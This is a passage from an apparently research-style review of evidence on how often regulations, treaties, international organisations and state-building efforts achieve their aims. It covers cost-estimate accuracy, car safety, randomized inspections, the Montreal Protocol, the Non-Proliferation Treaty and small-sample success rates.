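The first row comes closest here to a success rate for effects. Of the 23 rules that the researchers could judge, 14 (61%) achieved roughly the predicted reduction or more, and nine fell short. Not all nine were failures, because sometimes firms had been polluting less than the regulator believed, so there was less to remove. In other cases firms didn't comply. OSHA overestimated the reduction for five of its eight rules, and the EPA did so for four of ten.

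Twelve estimates of total cost were too high and only two were too low. (The paper's abstract gives six as too low, apparently by mistake.) Costs were lower than expected partly because many firms ignored some of the rules, and partly because of innovation. The devices that remove sulphur dioxide from power-station smoke were supposed to capture 80–85% of it and typically captured about 95%. When American officials estimated the cost of phasing out the gases that damage the ozone layer, nobody had a commercial process for making the substitute that most new car air conditioners used a few years later. But OSHA had also expected new smelting technologies to reduce workers' exposure to lead, and those technologies never took hold.

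Flyvbjerg found the opposite for roads, where costs usually exceed the budget. Harrington and colleagues suggest that incentives partly explain the difference. A government department and its contractor both want the project to go ahead, so neither gains from drawing attention to rising costs. Firms facing a new rule usually don't want it, and they complain loudly if the regulator's estimate looks too low.

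*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), the published version of the study, extended the sample to 28 rules and reached similar conclusions. Estimates of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

A larger review came from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which checks major regulations before agencies issue them. *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005) compared predicted and actual benefit-cost ratios for 47 federal rules. It judged 11 predictions accurate, 22 too high and 14 too low, and concluded that agencies overestimate both benefits and costs, but benefits more often. Harrington (2006), in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation*, found OMB's comparison problematic. In his own tally of 61 rules, 16 predicted ratios were accurate, 21 too high and 24 too low, which gives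 no sign of a consistent bias.

The two tallies differ on the direction of the errors, but in both, only about a quarter of the predictions were accurate. A rule can be worthwhile even if its predicted benefit-cost ratio was too high. For example, a regulator might expect benefits of five times the cost and get three times.

None of these samples is random. A rule could enter the first only if it had a proper estimate beforehand and a detailed study afterwards, and the researchers consulted more than 50 experts to find 25 that qualified. OMB reviewed about 600 rules in 2006 alone. Agencies had little reason to check their own forecasts, since the results might embarrass them. Independent researchers did most of the detailed studies, and they chose rules with good data. Eight of the 25 rules used market incentives such as tradable permits, which are rare in practice but popular with economists,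 and regulators had overestimated costs for at least seven of those eight. Rules that a court struck down before anyone had to comply have no actual costs to measure, so the researchers could not fully compare estimated and actual costs for the EPA's failed asbestos ban.

Even with more cases, it is hard to tell what would have happened without the regulations. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation*, which presents a later project covering 34 outcomes of 24 regulations, describes building a credible counterfactual as the most demanding part of the work.

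### Car safety after 1966

Any estimate of how well American car safety regulation worked depends heavily on assumptions about what would have happened without it. Cars had been in general use for more than forty years when Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, a year after the lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The Act led to a permanent regulator, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency's first standards applied to cars built from 1968 and required protective features including seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash.

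The US road death rate fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2010, a drop of 80%. But it had already fallen from about 24 in 1921. The average decline was a little over 3% a year before the 1966 Act and between 3% and 4% a year after it. From these rates alone, one could reasonably doubt that the law had any effect.

The economist Sam Peltzman doubted that mandatory safety devices had reduced road deaths. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he used data from 1947 to 1965 to estimate how the death rate varied with factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the share of young drivers, then projected the rate forward to 1972 as if there had been no regulation. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without the devices, but actual deaths roughly matched his projection. He argued that drivers who felt safer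 had taken more risks, so the gains to people inside cars were offset by harm to pedestrians and more non-fatal accidents.

His test came early, when many cars on the road in 1972 were older than the standards and most people with seat belts didn't wear them. *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) repeated this kind of analysis with data into the early 1980s. It found some sign of riskier driving, but the protective effect of the devices was much larger.

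Later researchers tested the theory in narrower settings. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Einav (2003) drew on the fact that states made seat belts mandatory at different times. They found that belt use reduced total deaths, although by well below NHTSA's estimate, and found no significant evidence that it made driving more careless. The results of Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) were closer to Peltzman's theory. They found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries among drivers in Washington State, which suggested that people had used the added safety to drive faster. Together, the studies make it likely that drivers offset part of the benefit of some devices. Peltzman's stronger claim, that they offset all of it, has held up poorly for seat belts.

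In a 2015 report, NHTSA statistician Charles Kahane estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, a much larger total than the sceptics would accept. Seat belts accounted for more than half. Kahane compared the risk of death in similar crashes with and without each device, then calculated how many more people would have died if no vehicle had been fitted with any of them. The total includes devices that manufacturers installed before any standard required them, so it is only an upper estimate of how many lives the law saved.

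Widespread seat belt use also came long after the first standards. Manufacturers fitted the belts promptly because they couldn't legally sell new cars without them, but most drivers didn't wear them. In 1974 NHTSA required a device that stopped the engine from starting until the front occupants had buckled up, and the public disliked it so much that Congress banned the requirement within the year. Only about 14% of drivers wore belts in the early 1980s. States then began to require belt use, starting with New York in 1984, and it rose to about half of drivers by 1990 and about 90% by the late 2010s. An evaluation in 1980 would have found that very few drivers wore belts, even though manufacturers had fully complied.

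The safety researcher Leonard Evans calculated in *Traffic Safety* (2004) that road deaths fell by 16% in the United States between 1979 and 2002, and by 46% to 51% in Britain, Canada and Australia. He blamed the smaller American decline on a preference for redesigning cars over changing how people drive. The comparison is rough because population and traffic grew at different rates, but the American regulator may have done less than was possible, even if it saved many lives.

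### What inspectors and auditors change

Historical comparisons like these always allow other explanations. Choosing firms for inspection at random rules out most of them, because the choice doesn't depend on the regulator's suspicions.

California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched each of 409 workplaces inspected this way between 1996 and 2006 with a similar one that had been eligible but was not chosen. Over the following four years, the inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries, and their injury claims cost 26% less. Inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, sales or the firms' survival. The margins of error were wide, so the true effect on injuries could be considerably smaller or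 larger.

The same three researchers later found a similar effect nationally in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), which studied an OSHA programme that also assigned some inspections at random. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of about 9%. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by using a better statistical model to choose which workplaces to inspect. An agency's effect therefore depends on where it sends its inspectors as well as how many it has.

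An inspection helps only if the inspector reports what is there. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement at 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers made these changes:

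- the regulator assigned the auditor, and the plant had no say;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- independent teams measured some of the plants again to check the auditor's figures;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, tiny particles of soot and dust. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. But it shows that honest measurement can reduce pollution without a change in the legal limit. This is relevant wherever firms hire their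 own auditors, including for audits of AI.

More inspection isn't always enough. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second experiment by the same four economists in Gujarat, in which the regulator more than doubled its inspections of randomly chosen plants. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator usually reserved serious penalties for extreme polluters and already knew fairly well which plants those were, so most of the extra visits went to plants that had little to fear. Evidence from American paper mills fits this explanation, though the penalties weren't randomly assigned. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that after one additional fine on a mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds in the next year, apparently because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious.

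### Regulatory capture

All this assumes that the regulator wants firms to obey. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He reasoned that a few firms with a lot at stake will organise and lobby, while millions of consumers who each lose a little won't. Later writers call the result regulatory capture.

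The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes on flights between American states from 1938. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled domestic services and approved none. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, outside the Board's control, charged roughly half as much for comparable distances.

Airline deregulation fits Stigler's theory less well. Congress voted for it in 1978, although most of the big carriers opposed it, and the Board closed at the end of 1984. If the industry had fully controlled its regulation, it should have been able to keep it. The phase-down of leaded petrol also fits the theory poorly, since the EPA continued with it while companies fought it in court. The cost reviews also undercut the related suspicion that agencies understate costs because they want more regulation. Harrington and colleagues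 found no such pattern at the EPA or OSHA.

Studies differ on whether officials favour firms before leaving for private-sector jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more toughly, perhaps because this demonstrated their skill. Officials' incentives seem to depend on whether future employers value favours or expertise.

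A rule that benefits established firms is not enough to show capture, though critics also tend to infer capture from it. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) models drug approval and finds that a regulator that is only learning about products and responding to patients can still favour companies that entered the market early. Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), therefore require evidence that the industry sought to influence the regulator, and that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry as a result. Many accusations of capture offer only part of this evidence. But successful influence is often private, so a lack of proof is weak evidence that a regulator is independent.

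Capture also makes the survival figures harder to interpret. One old explanation, which Carpenter and Lewis trace to the political scientist Herbert Simon and his colleagues, is that agencies last by building support among the groups they deal with. For a regulator, the best-organised of those groups is often the industry it regulates. Fixed terms and budget independence protect an agency from presidents much more than from those firms. The Interstate Commerce Commission lasted 108 years, and for much of that time it shielded railways and trucking companies from competition.

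## How often treaties and international organisations work

A national regulator can fine a company or take it to court. Treaties bind governments, which rarely face comparable penalties and can usually withdraw, so treaties might do worse than agencies. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) made the first attempt to pool the evidence across many fields, in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects quantitatively. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Those 82 covered 53 treaties and provided 199 estimates.

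### What the pooled studies measure

One study might count tonnes of sulphur and another the share of children who work, so the team needed a common scale. In planning the review, Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016), in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, proposed the standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (average outcome with the treaty − average outcome without it) ÷ standard deviation of the outcome

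On this scale 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The finished review used a different measure. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, report that the team converted the results to Z-statistics:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error of the estimate

The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is, so Z mixes the size of an effect with how precisely it was measured. Suppose one study finds that a treaty cut emissions by 1%, with a standard error of 0.25 points, and another finds a cut of 10%, with a standard error of 10 points. The first gets a Z of 4 and the second a Z of 1, although the second estimate is ten times as large. The pooled figures are therefore a much better guide to how clearly researchers could detect an effect than to how big it was.

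The table combines the results by field with the treaty counts from Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. Here, an enforcement mechanism is a provision for a specific sanction, such as a financial penalty or expulsion.

| Field | Treaties evaluated | With an enforcement mechanism | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | effect in the intended direction |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | no clear effect |
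| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | no clear effect in any of the four fields |

"Mostly failed" refers to the average effect in each field, not to a count of failed treaties. The review averaged the estimates in each field and counted the field as doing badly if the margin of error around its average included zero. Suppose two of five environmental treaties cut pollution by 20% and the other three change nothing. The average cut is 8%, but with a handful of noisy studies, the margin of error could easily run from −4% to 20%. The field would then show no clear effect even though two of its treaties had worked. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade and finance have either not worked or not received enough rigorous study, and the pooled average doesn't show which.

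Individual verdicts are also disputable. Down To Earth lists the Sofia protocol on nitrogen oxides among the weaker performers, but Isaksen attributes a sizeable cut in emissions to it. The treaty with the worst results in the review is the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the pooled studies associate with worse human rights practices and more child labour. This evidence is too weak to conclude that the convention harmed children, because every UN member except the United States has ratified it, most of them within a few years, which leaves researchers few non-members for comparison. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, an analysis of child deaths and vaccination rates, was, as far as its researchers knew, only the second quantitative study of the convention's effects.

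The 53 treaties are not a random sample either. More than 250,000 treaties exist. Most are between two countries, and the review excluded those, but researchers studied only a small and probably prominent minority of the rest. The sample also omits failed negotiations, such as the UN plastics treaty talks, which collapsed for the second time in August 2025, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*.

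The exception for trade and finance seems better supported, but economists have disputed it too. Andrew Rose, in *Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?* (2004), found little sign that members of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, traded more than non-members. Baier and Bergstrand, in *Do Free Trade Agreements Actually Increase Members' International Trade?* (2007), accounted for countries choosing their partners and estimated that a free trade agreement roughly doubles trade between two members within ten years.

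According to Poirier, trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. A plausible reason is that trade agreements have a built-in penalty. If one government raises its tariffs, its partners can raise theirs, and exporters on both sides will complain. Governments have no equivalent response when they learn that another government has tortured prisoners.

### Enforcement, shallow promises and norms

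Outside trade and finance, the review found that enforcement was the only feature of treaty design associated with better results. Complaint procedures, outside oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement mechanisms. The evidence for this strong recommendation is thin, because only two of the 33 treaties evaluated in these fields had such mechanisms. Both were environmental, and anything else that sets them apart could explain why they did better.

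The recommendation also falls on one side of an old dispute. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that governments keep most of their treaty commitments. They thought breaches usually result from vague wording or a lack of money and staff, so clearer rules and practical help do more good than punishment. *International Environmental Treaty Enforcement* (2006) quotes their view that putting sanctions into treaties is "largely a waste of time".

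The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance was generally high, but perhaps only because most treaties required little. They judged treaties by the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty moves governments from what they would have done without it. By that measure the whaling quotas were shallow, even though compliance with them was nearly perfect on paper.

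Depth changes how much enforcement a treaty needs. In the simplest version of the argument, a government obeys if

cost of obeying < chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

A 10% chance of losing $200 million is an expected loss of $20 million. That is enough to deter breaking a promise that costs $5 million to keep, but not one that costs $50 million. So the success of shallow treaties without sanctions doesn't show that deep ones could work without them. The argument doesn't establish how many treaties are shallow, which would take counterfactual estimates of the kind the review tried to collect.

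Defenders of treaties also reply that the argument about depth takes governments' wishes as given. Negotiating and signing a treaty can change what officials and voters regard as acceptable, so that a government later obeys willingly and appears to have given up nothing. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* argues that negotiation and ratification gave the norms in the World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco convention a legitimacy that helps governments act on them. Uruguay also relied on the convention to defend its restrictions on cigarette packaging against a legal challenge by the tobacco company Philip Morris, and won in 2016.

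The review offers some support for this reply. Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found larger effects than those that started from ratification or entry into force, and the researchers suggest that the attention and contact around negotiations may matter more than the legal obligation. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed when they were already changing course, as may have happened with sulphur emissions in the early 1980s, or if the effects of signing soon wore off. Down To Earth reports that one study of the Convention against Torture found signatories less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that the treaty made torture more likely. Some governments may sign only for the diplomatic credit.

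### How many international organisations stay alive

Many treaties create an organisation to run them, and organisations are easier to count than effects. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39%, no longer existed. These had lasted 23 years on average, and about a fifth of them had lasted less than ten. The 39% is lower than the 59% for American federal agencies, but the two counts cover different periods and define an ending differently.

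In *The Death of Major International Organizations*, Dijkstra and Debre (2022) rechecked a similar list of 534 organisations and found a lower figure, 140 deaths or 26%. They also separated major organisations, which have many members, strong institutions or a large staff, from minor ones. Only 10% of the major organisations had died, against 33% of the minor ones. The distinction is useful because an overall total counts the League of Nations and the International Wool Study Group as one death each. The League's members closed it in 1946 because they had just founded the United Nations, so the effort continued under a new organisation.

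Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations with a large and varied membership were more likely to survive. In the treaty review, however, effects seemed to shrink as more countries took part in the negotiations. Poirier and Hoffman call this relationship only suggestive, but it makes sense, because a text that needs the consent of more than 100 governments tends to lose its demanding provisions during negotiation. An organisation with many members and a broad remit can survive by finding new tasks when old ones disappear.

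An organisation can also go on existing and do very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to measure this for 70 international organisations that aim at free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. She first used a gravity model, a standard tool in economics, to predict how much each pair of countries should trade, given the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. Then she compared the prediction with actual trade and sorted each organisation, year by year, into one of three states:

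- dead, if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* did not list it that year or listed it as inactive;
- zombie, if it kept operating but its members traded less than the model predicted;
- alive, if it met at least once and its members traded as much as predicted or more.

Organisations were coded as alive in about 52% of the annual observations, as zombies in nearly 38% and as dead in about 10%. These shares measure how much time organisations spent in each state, and an organisation's state can improve. The Arab Maghreb Union in North Africa became a zombie in 1994, when its leaders stopped meeting, and was alive again in 2013.

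An organisation that did nothing for trade would still have roughly an even chance of passing the trade test, because a gravity model estimated on many pairs of countries predicts too much trade about as often as too little. The 52% is therefore not the share of organisations that had an effect. The test can also be too harsh on organisations that succeed at something other than trade. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little on trade, but from 1990 it turned to security and built what many observers consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Gray's figures are better evidence about whether organisations become established, and on that question they are discouraging. Even in the field where treaties have their best record, nearly half of the entries describe bodies that had stopped working or whose members traded less than their circumstances predicted.

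Gray's explanation is staffing. Organisations did better when their officials could make decisions without waiting for member states, and when their headquarters were in cities where capable people wanted to live. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay the US State Department gives staff posted there, which ranged from nothing in Brussels to 50% in Freetown, home of the struggling Mano River Union. Unpleasant postings are often in poor or unstable regions, where trade suffers for other reasons. Gray controlled for members' income and for conflict between them, but these controls are unlikely to account for all of those reasons.

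In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a United Nations University brief, Gray (2026) replaces the trade benchmark with a comparison of an organisation's meetings and activities against its own recent past. Activities are outputs such as decisions, reports or loans. Users can choose other indicators where they fit better, such as the number of cases a court resolves.

| | Fewer meetings | Steady meetings | More meetings |
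|---|---|---|---|
| Less activity | decline | stagnation | stagnation or transition |
| Steady activity | stagnation | life | stagnation or transition |
| More activity | change | change | life (growth) |

The new category, change, covers bodies that survive by doing something different. The United States set up the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid, and it lost its purpose as the aid ended. Its members kept meeting through the late 1950s but achieved little. In 1961 they turned it into the OECD, which now compares and reviews economic policies. Anyone assessing the organisation in 1958 would have found it stagnant and probably recommended closing it.

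Gray distinguishes vitality from effectiveness, since a busy organisation may produce nothing of substance and a dormant one may be worth keeping for a crisis. The new method is useful for diagnosing individual organisations but less useful for estimating a base rate, because it compares each organisation with its own baseline, so one that stays weak can look stable.

### The Montreal Protocol

People discussing international rules for AI often cite two agreements that governments reached after the technology they covered was already in use. The first is the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on gases that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers had sold chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators since the 1930s, and later for spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy ozone, and within several years a few countries, including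 the United States, banned them from most spray cans. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

The original Montreal Protocol required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by about 1999. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones, and covered more substances. Several things made the tightening possible. Chemical companies found substitutes, and the largest producer, DuPont, could expect to profit from selling them. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Developing countries got extra time and money from a fund, created in 1990, into which richer countries have paid more than $4 billion.

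Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. The UN Environment Programme reports that the parties have phased out about 99% of controlled ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. But in 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards. Some of the substitutes are also powerful greenhouse gases, which the parties agreed in 2016 to phase down.

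Some of the cuts in CFCs might have happened without the Montreal Protocol. In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) found that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s were consistent with governments acting in their own interest, without any binding agreement. Many had cut by more than the protocol required. Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world with no regulation at all, in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year and two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The loss without a treaty would probably have been smaller, because the United States and others had already begun to restrict CFCs at home.

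The true effect lies between the two, and is probably well above zero. Murdoch and Sandler's evidence covers only the early years, when the protocol was shallow in Downs and his colleagues' sense. The trade rules and the fund mattered most later, when the limits tightened and developing countries had to meet them too. The government of a poor country where demand for refrigerators was growing had much less reason to give up CFCs on its own.

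### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nuclear weapons had existed for 23 years when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The treaty allows the five states that had tested one before 1967 to have nuclear weapons, and commits those five to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

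In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel had probably built weapons without announcing a test. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them before it joined in 1991.

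The gap between the 15 or 20 nuclear powers Kennedy mentioned and the actual seven may overstate the treaty's effect, although the treaty often gets the credit. Kennedy was warning about what might happen if diplomacy failed, and he had a test ban to promote. Officials at the time also tended to base their predictions on which countries could build a bomb, and many of those countries turned out not to want one.

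The agency's board has formally found six states in breach of their inspection agreements, out of more than 180 members without a right to nuclear weapons, which implies that about 97% have complied. This compliance rate has the same weakness, because most of those countries would never have tried to build the weapons. A better denominator is the roughly 30 states that Philipp Bleek's chronology *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) lists as having at least explored building them. Ten succeeded, so about two-thirds stopped short, though some had lost interest before they joined the treaty. Sweden, for example, was already winding down its weapons research when it signed in 1968.

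In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to correct for the fact that states choose whether to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by modelling which states were likely to ratify it. They still found that members were much less likely to pursue nuclear weapons than similar non-members. Their result is the best statistical evidence that the treaty had an effect of its own, but it depends on having measured why states join, and outsiders can't observe a government's private intentions.

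Other scholars give more credit to American alliances and threats. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, and the United States pressed it to give up the programme and to ratify the treaty, which it did in 1975. Taiwan had ratified in 1970 but worked towards a weapon anyway, until the United States forced it to shut down its main reactor in 1988. However, inspectors had helped to expose suspicious work in Taiwan in the 1970s, and the treaty gave the United States a legal basis for its demands. The effects of the treaty and of American pressure are therefore hard to separate, even in a single country.

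## How often state-building succeeds

In state-building, outsiders, often backed by an army, try to create working public institutions in another country. American writers usually call this nation-building. It aims to change the government itself, whereas South Korea and Taiwan were asked to change only one policy under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several researchers have counted how often state-building works, and their success rates range from about 20% to almost 90%, mostly because they counted different things.

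### The main counts

The figure people quote most often comes from *Lessons from the Past* (2003), a policy brief published just after the United States invaded Iraq. The political scientist Minxin Pei and his coauthor, Sara Kasper, found only four of 16 cases in which democracy had lasted for ten years after American forces left.

In *Lessons from the Past* (full text reprinted by IslamiCity), Pei and Kasper started with more than 200 American military interventions and kept those in which the United States replaced a regime or saved one from collapse, sent large numbers of ground troops, and helped to run the country. They counted a country as democratic if it scored above 3 on Polity, an index from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). The four successes were West Germany, Japan, Grenada and Panama after 1989. The failures included three occupations of Cuba, two each of Haiti and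 the Dominican Republic, and the wars in South Vietnam and Cambodia.

The denominator should be 15, because Pei and Kasper didn't score Afghanistan, where American troops had arrived less than two years earlier. American troops never left Germany or Japan, so the ten years for those two must run from the end of the occupation. In *Why Nation-Building Fails in Mid-Course After U.S. Intervention*, Pei, Amin and Garz (2004) did a recount and found three successes in 14. They left out Afghanistan and Grenada, which is too small for Polity to cover.

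Payne, in *Does Nation-Building Work?* (2006), used a longer list. He counted every case from 1850 to 2000 in which American or British ground troops supported a deliberate effort to establish a democracy, and found 51, of which 14 succeeded. The American Conservative's *Deconstructing Nation Building*, a shorter version of his article, explains how he coded them. Payne set no deadline for success. He checked each country's political history after the troops left for large and repeated breakdowns, such as civil war or the suppression of opposition parties. A few arrests or a simple coup didn't disqualify a country. By his lists, eight of 24 American occupations succeeded and six of 27 British ones. Most of the British cases were colonies that Britain had ruled for decades, so they count as nation-building only in a loose sense.

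RAND, an American research organisation, produced a series of studies under James Dobbins, a former diplomat. The first, *America's Role in Nation-Building*, gave verdicts rather than scores to seven American operations: West Germany and Japan were very successful, Bosnia and Kosovo were partial successes, Somalia and Haiti were failures, and Afghanistan was too early to judge. A 2005 study compared eight operations led by the UN with eight led by the United States, and a 2013 study covered 20 operations since the Cold War. In a separate project, *What Have We Learned About Establishing Internal Security in Nation-Building?*, RAND assessed whether violence fell and the rule of law improved in nine countries.

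| Count | Cases | What counts as success | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and Kasper | 16 American interventions | Polity score above 3 | ten years after exit | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Pei and colleagues | 14 of the same cases | democracy stays at a high level | within ten years of exit | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Payne | 51 American and British occupations | no large, repeated breakdown of democracy | after exit, no fixed limit | 14 of 51 (27%) |
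| RAND, 2005, UN-led | 8 | at peace / democratic | in 2004 | 7 of 8 / 6 of 8 |
| RAND, 2005, US-led | 8 | at peace / democratic | in 2004 | 4 of 8 / 4 of 8 |
| RAND, 2013 | 20 operations since the Cold War | at peace | in 2012 | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| RAND, internal security | 9 | less violence and better rule of law | over about five years | 2 of 9 (22%) |

### How definitions change the rate

Thirteen of Pei and Kasper's cases also appear on Payne's list, and the two counts agree on 12 of them. The exception is the Dominican Republic after the 1965 intervention. Payne calls it a success, but Pei and colleagues call it a failure because President Joaquín Balaguer won re-election in 1970 and 1974 by intimidating his opponents, and democratization resumed only in 1978. Payne considers a partly rigged election a bad sign but doesn't disqualify a case for it, and he sets no ten-year limit.

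The choice of cases matters more. Payne includes the occupations of Italy and Austria after the Second World War, both successes, but Pei and Kasper don't. Adding them to the 15 cases Pei and Kasper scored would raise the success rate from 27% to 35%. The choice of cases also affects the advice researchers draw from the record. Dobbins wrote that no effort at enforced democratization had taken hold in less than five years. But Payne lists Italy (1943–45) and Grenada (1983–85) as successes that took about two years each, and neither is among RAND's seven cases. Some long occupations have failed, including those of Haiti (20 years) and Panama (33 years).

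RAND's rates are mostly higher because they measure peace. The 2013 study counted a country as peaceful if it had no war, which usually meant fewer than 1,000 battle deaths a year. El Salvador qualified despite its high rate of violent crime. The study also recorded changes in the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness over the first ten years of each operation, and the average gain was only 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. If success meant a gain of at least one point, an arbitrary threshold, only four of the 17 countries with data (24%) would pass. Of all the counts, this one comes closest to measuring state-building in the strict sense, and its success rate is about the same as Pei's and Payne's.

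Studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same country, as they do about Panama after 1989. Pei, Kasper and Payne looked at democracy, and all count Panama as a success. RAND's internal-security project counts it as a failure because violence had not fallen and the rule of law had not improved.

Whether a mission counts as a success also depends on when it is assessed. In a Brookings (2012) transcript, a member of the RAND team describes the test as whether a place is peaceful and democratic "today". By that test, the UN's mission to the Congo in 1960–64 failed because of wars that began in the 1990s, although the country had avoided large-scale conflict for more than a decade after the troops left. Haiti was not at peace in 2004 but was in 2012. Sudan passed in 2012, but RAND (2020) listed it among six countries with active conflict at the end of 2017.

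Some of this disorder comes from the missions themselves. Barton (2008), in *Measuring Progress in International State Building and Reconstruction*, calls defining success one of the toughest jobs after a conflict. He complains that missions tend not to record a baseline or commission regular independent reviews. Researchers then have to rely on national indices designed for other purposes.

### What four cases in sixteen can support

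Even with a fixed definition, 16 cases are few. Suppose every attempt had the same underlying chance of success. Four successes in 16 would then be compatible with a wide range of chances, and a standard way to calculate that range is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.25 and n = 16, this becomes

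(0.25 + 0.120 ± 0.244) ÷ 1.240

or about 10% to 50%. The middle of the range is 30%, slightly above the observed 25%, because the formula pulls small samples towards one half.

Payne's longer list gives a narrower range, from 17% to 41%. In RAND's comparison, seven of the eight countries where the UN led were peaceful, which gives a range of 53% to 98%. Four of the eight where the United States led were peaceful, which gives a range of 22% to 78%. With so few cases, the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

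These ranges understate the true uncertainty. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but three of Pei and Kasper's 16 were in Cuba, and Cambodia in 1970 did not have the same chance of success as Japan in 1945. Because the 16 are a complete list, there is no sampling error in describing the past, but predicting another attempt still requires the interval, or a wider one.

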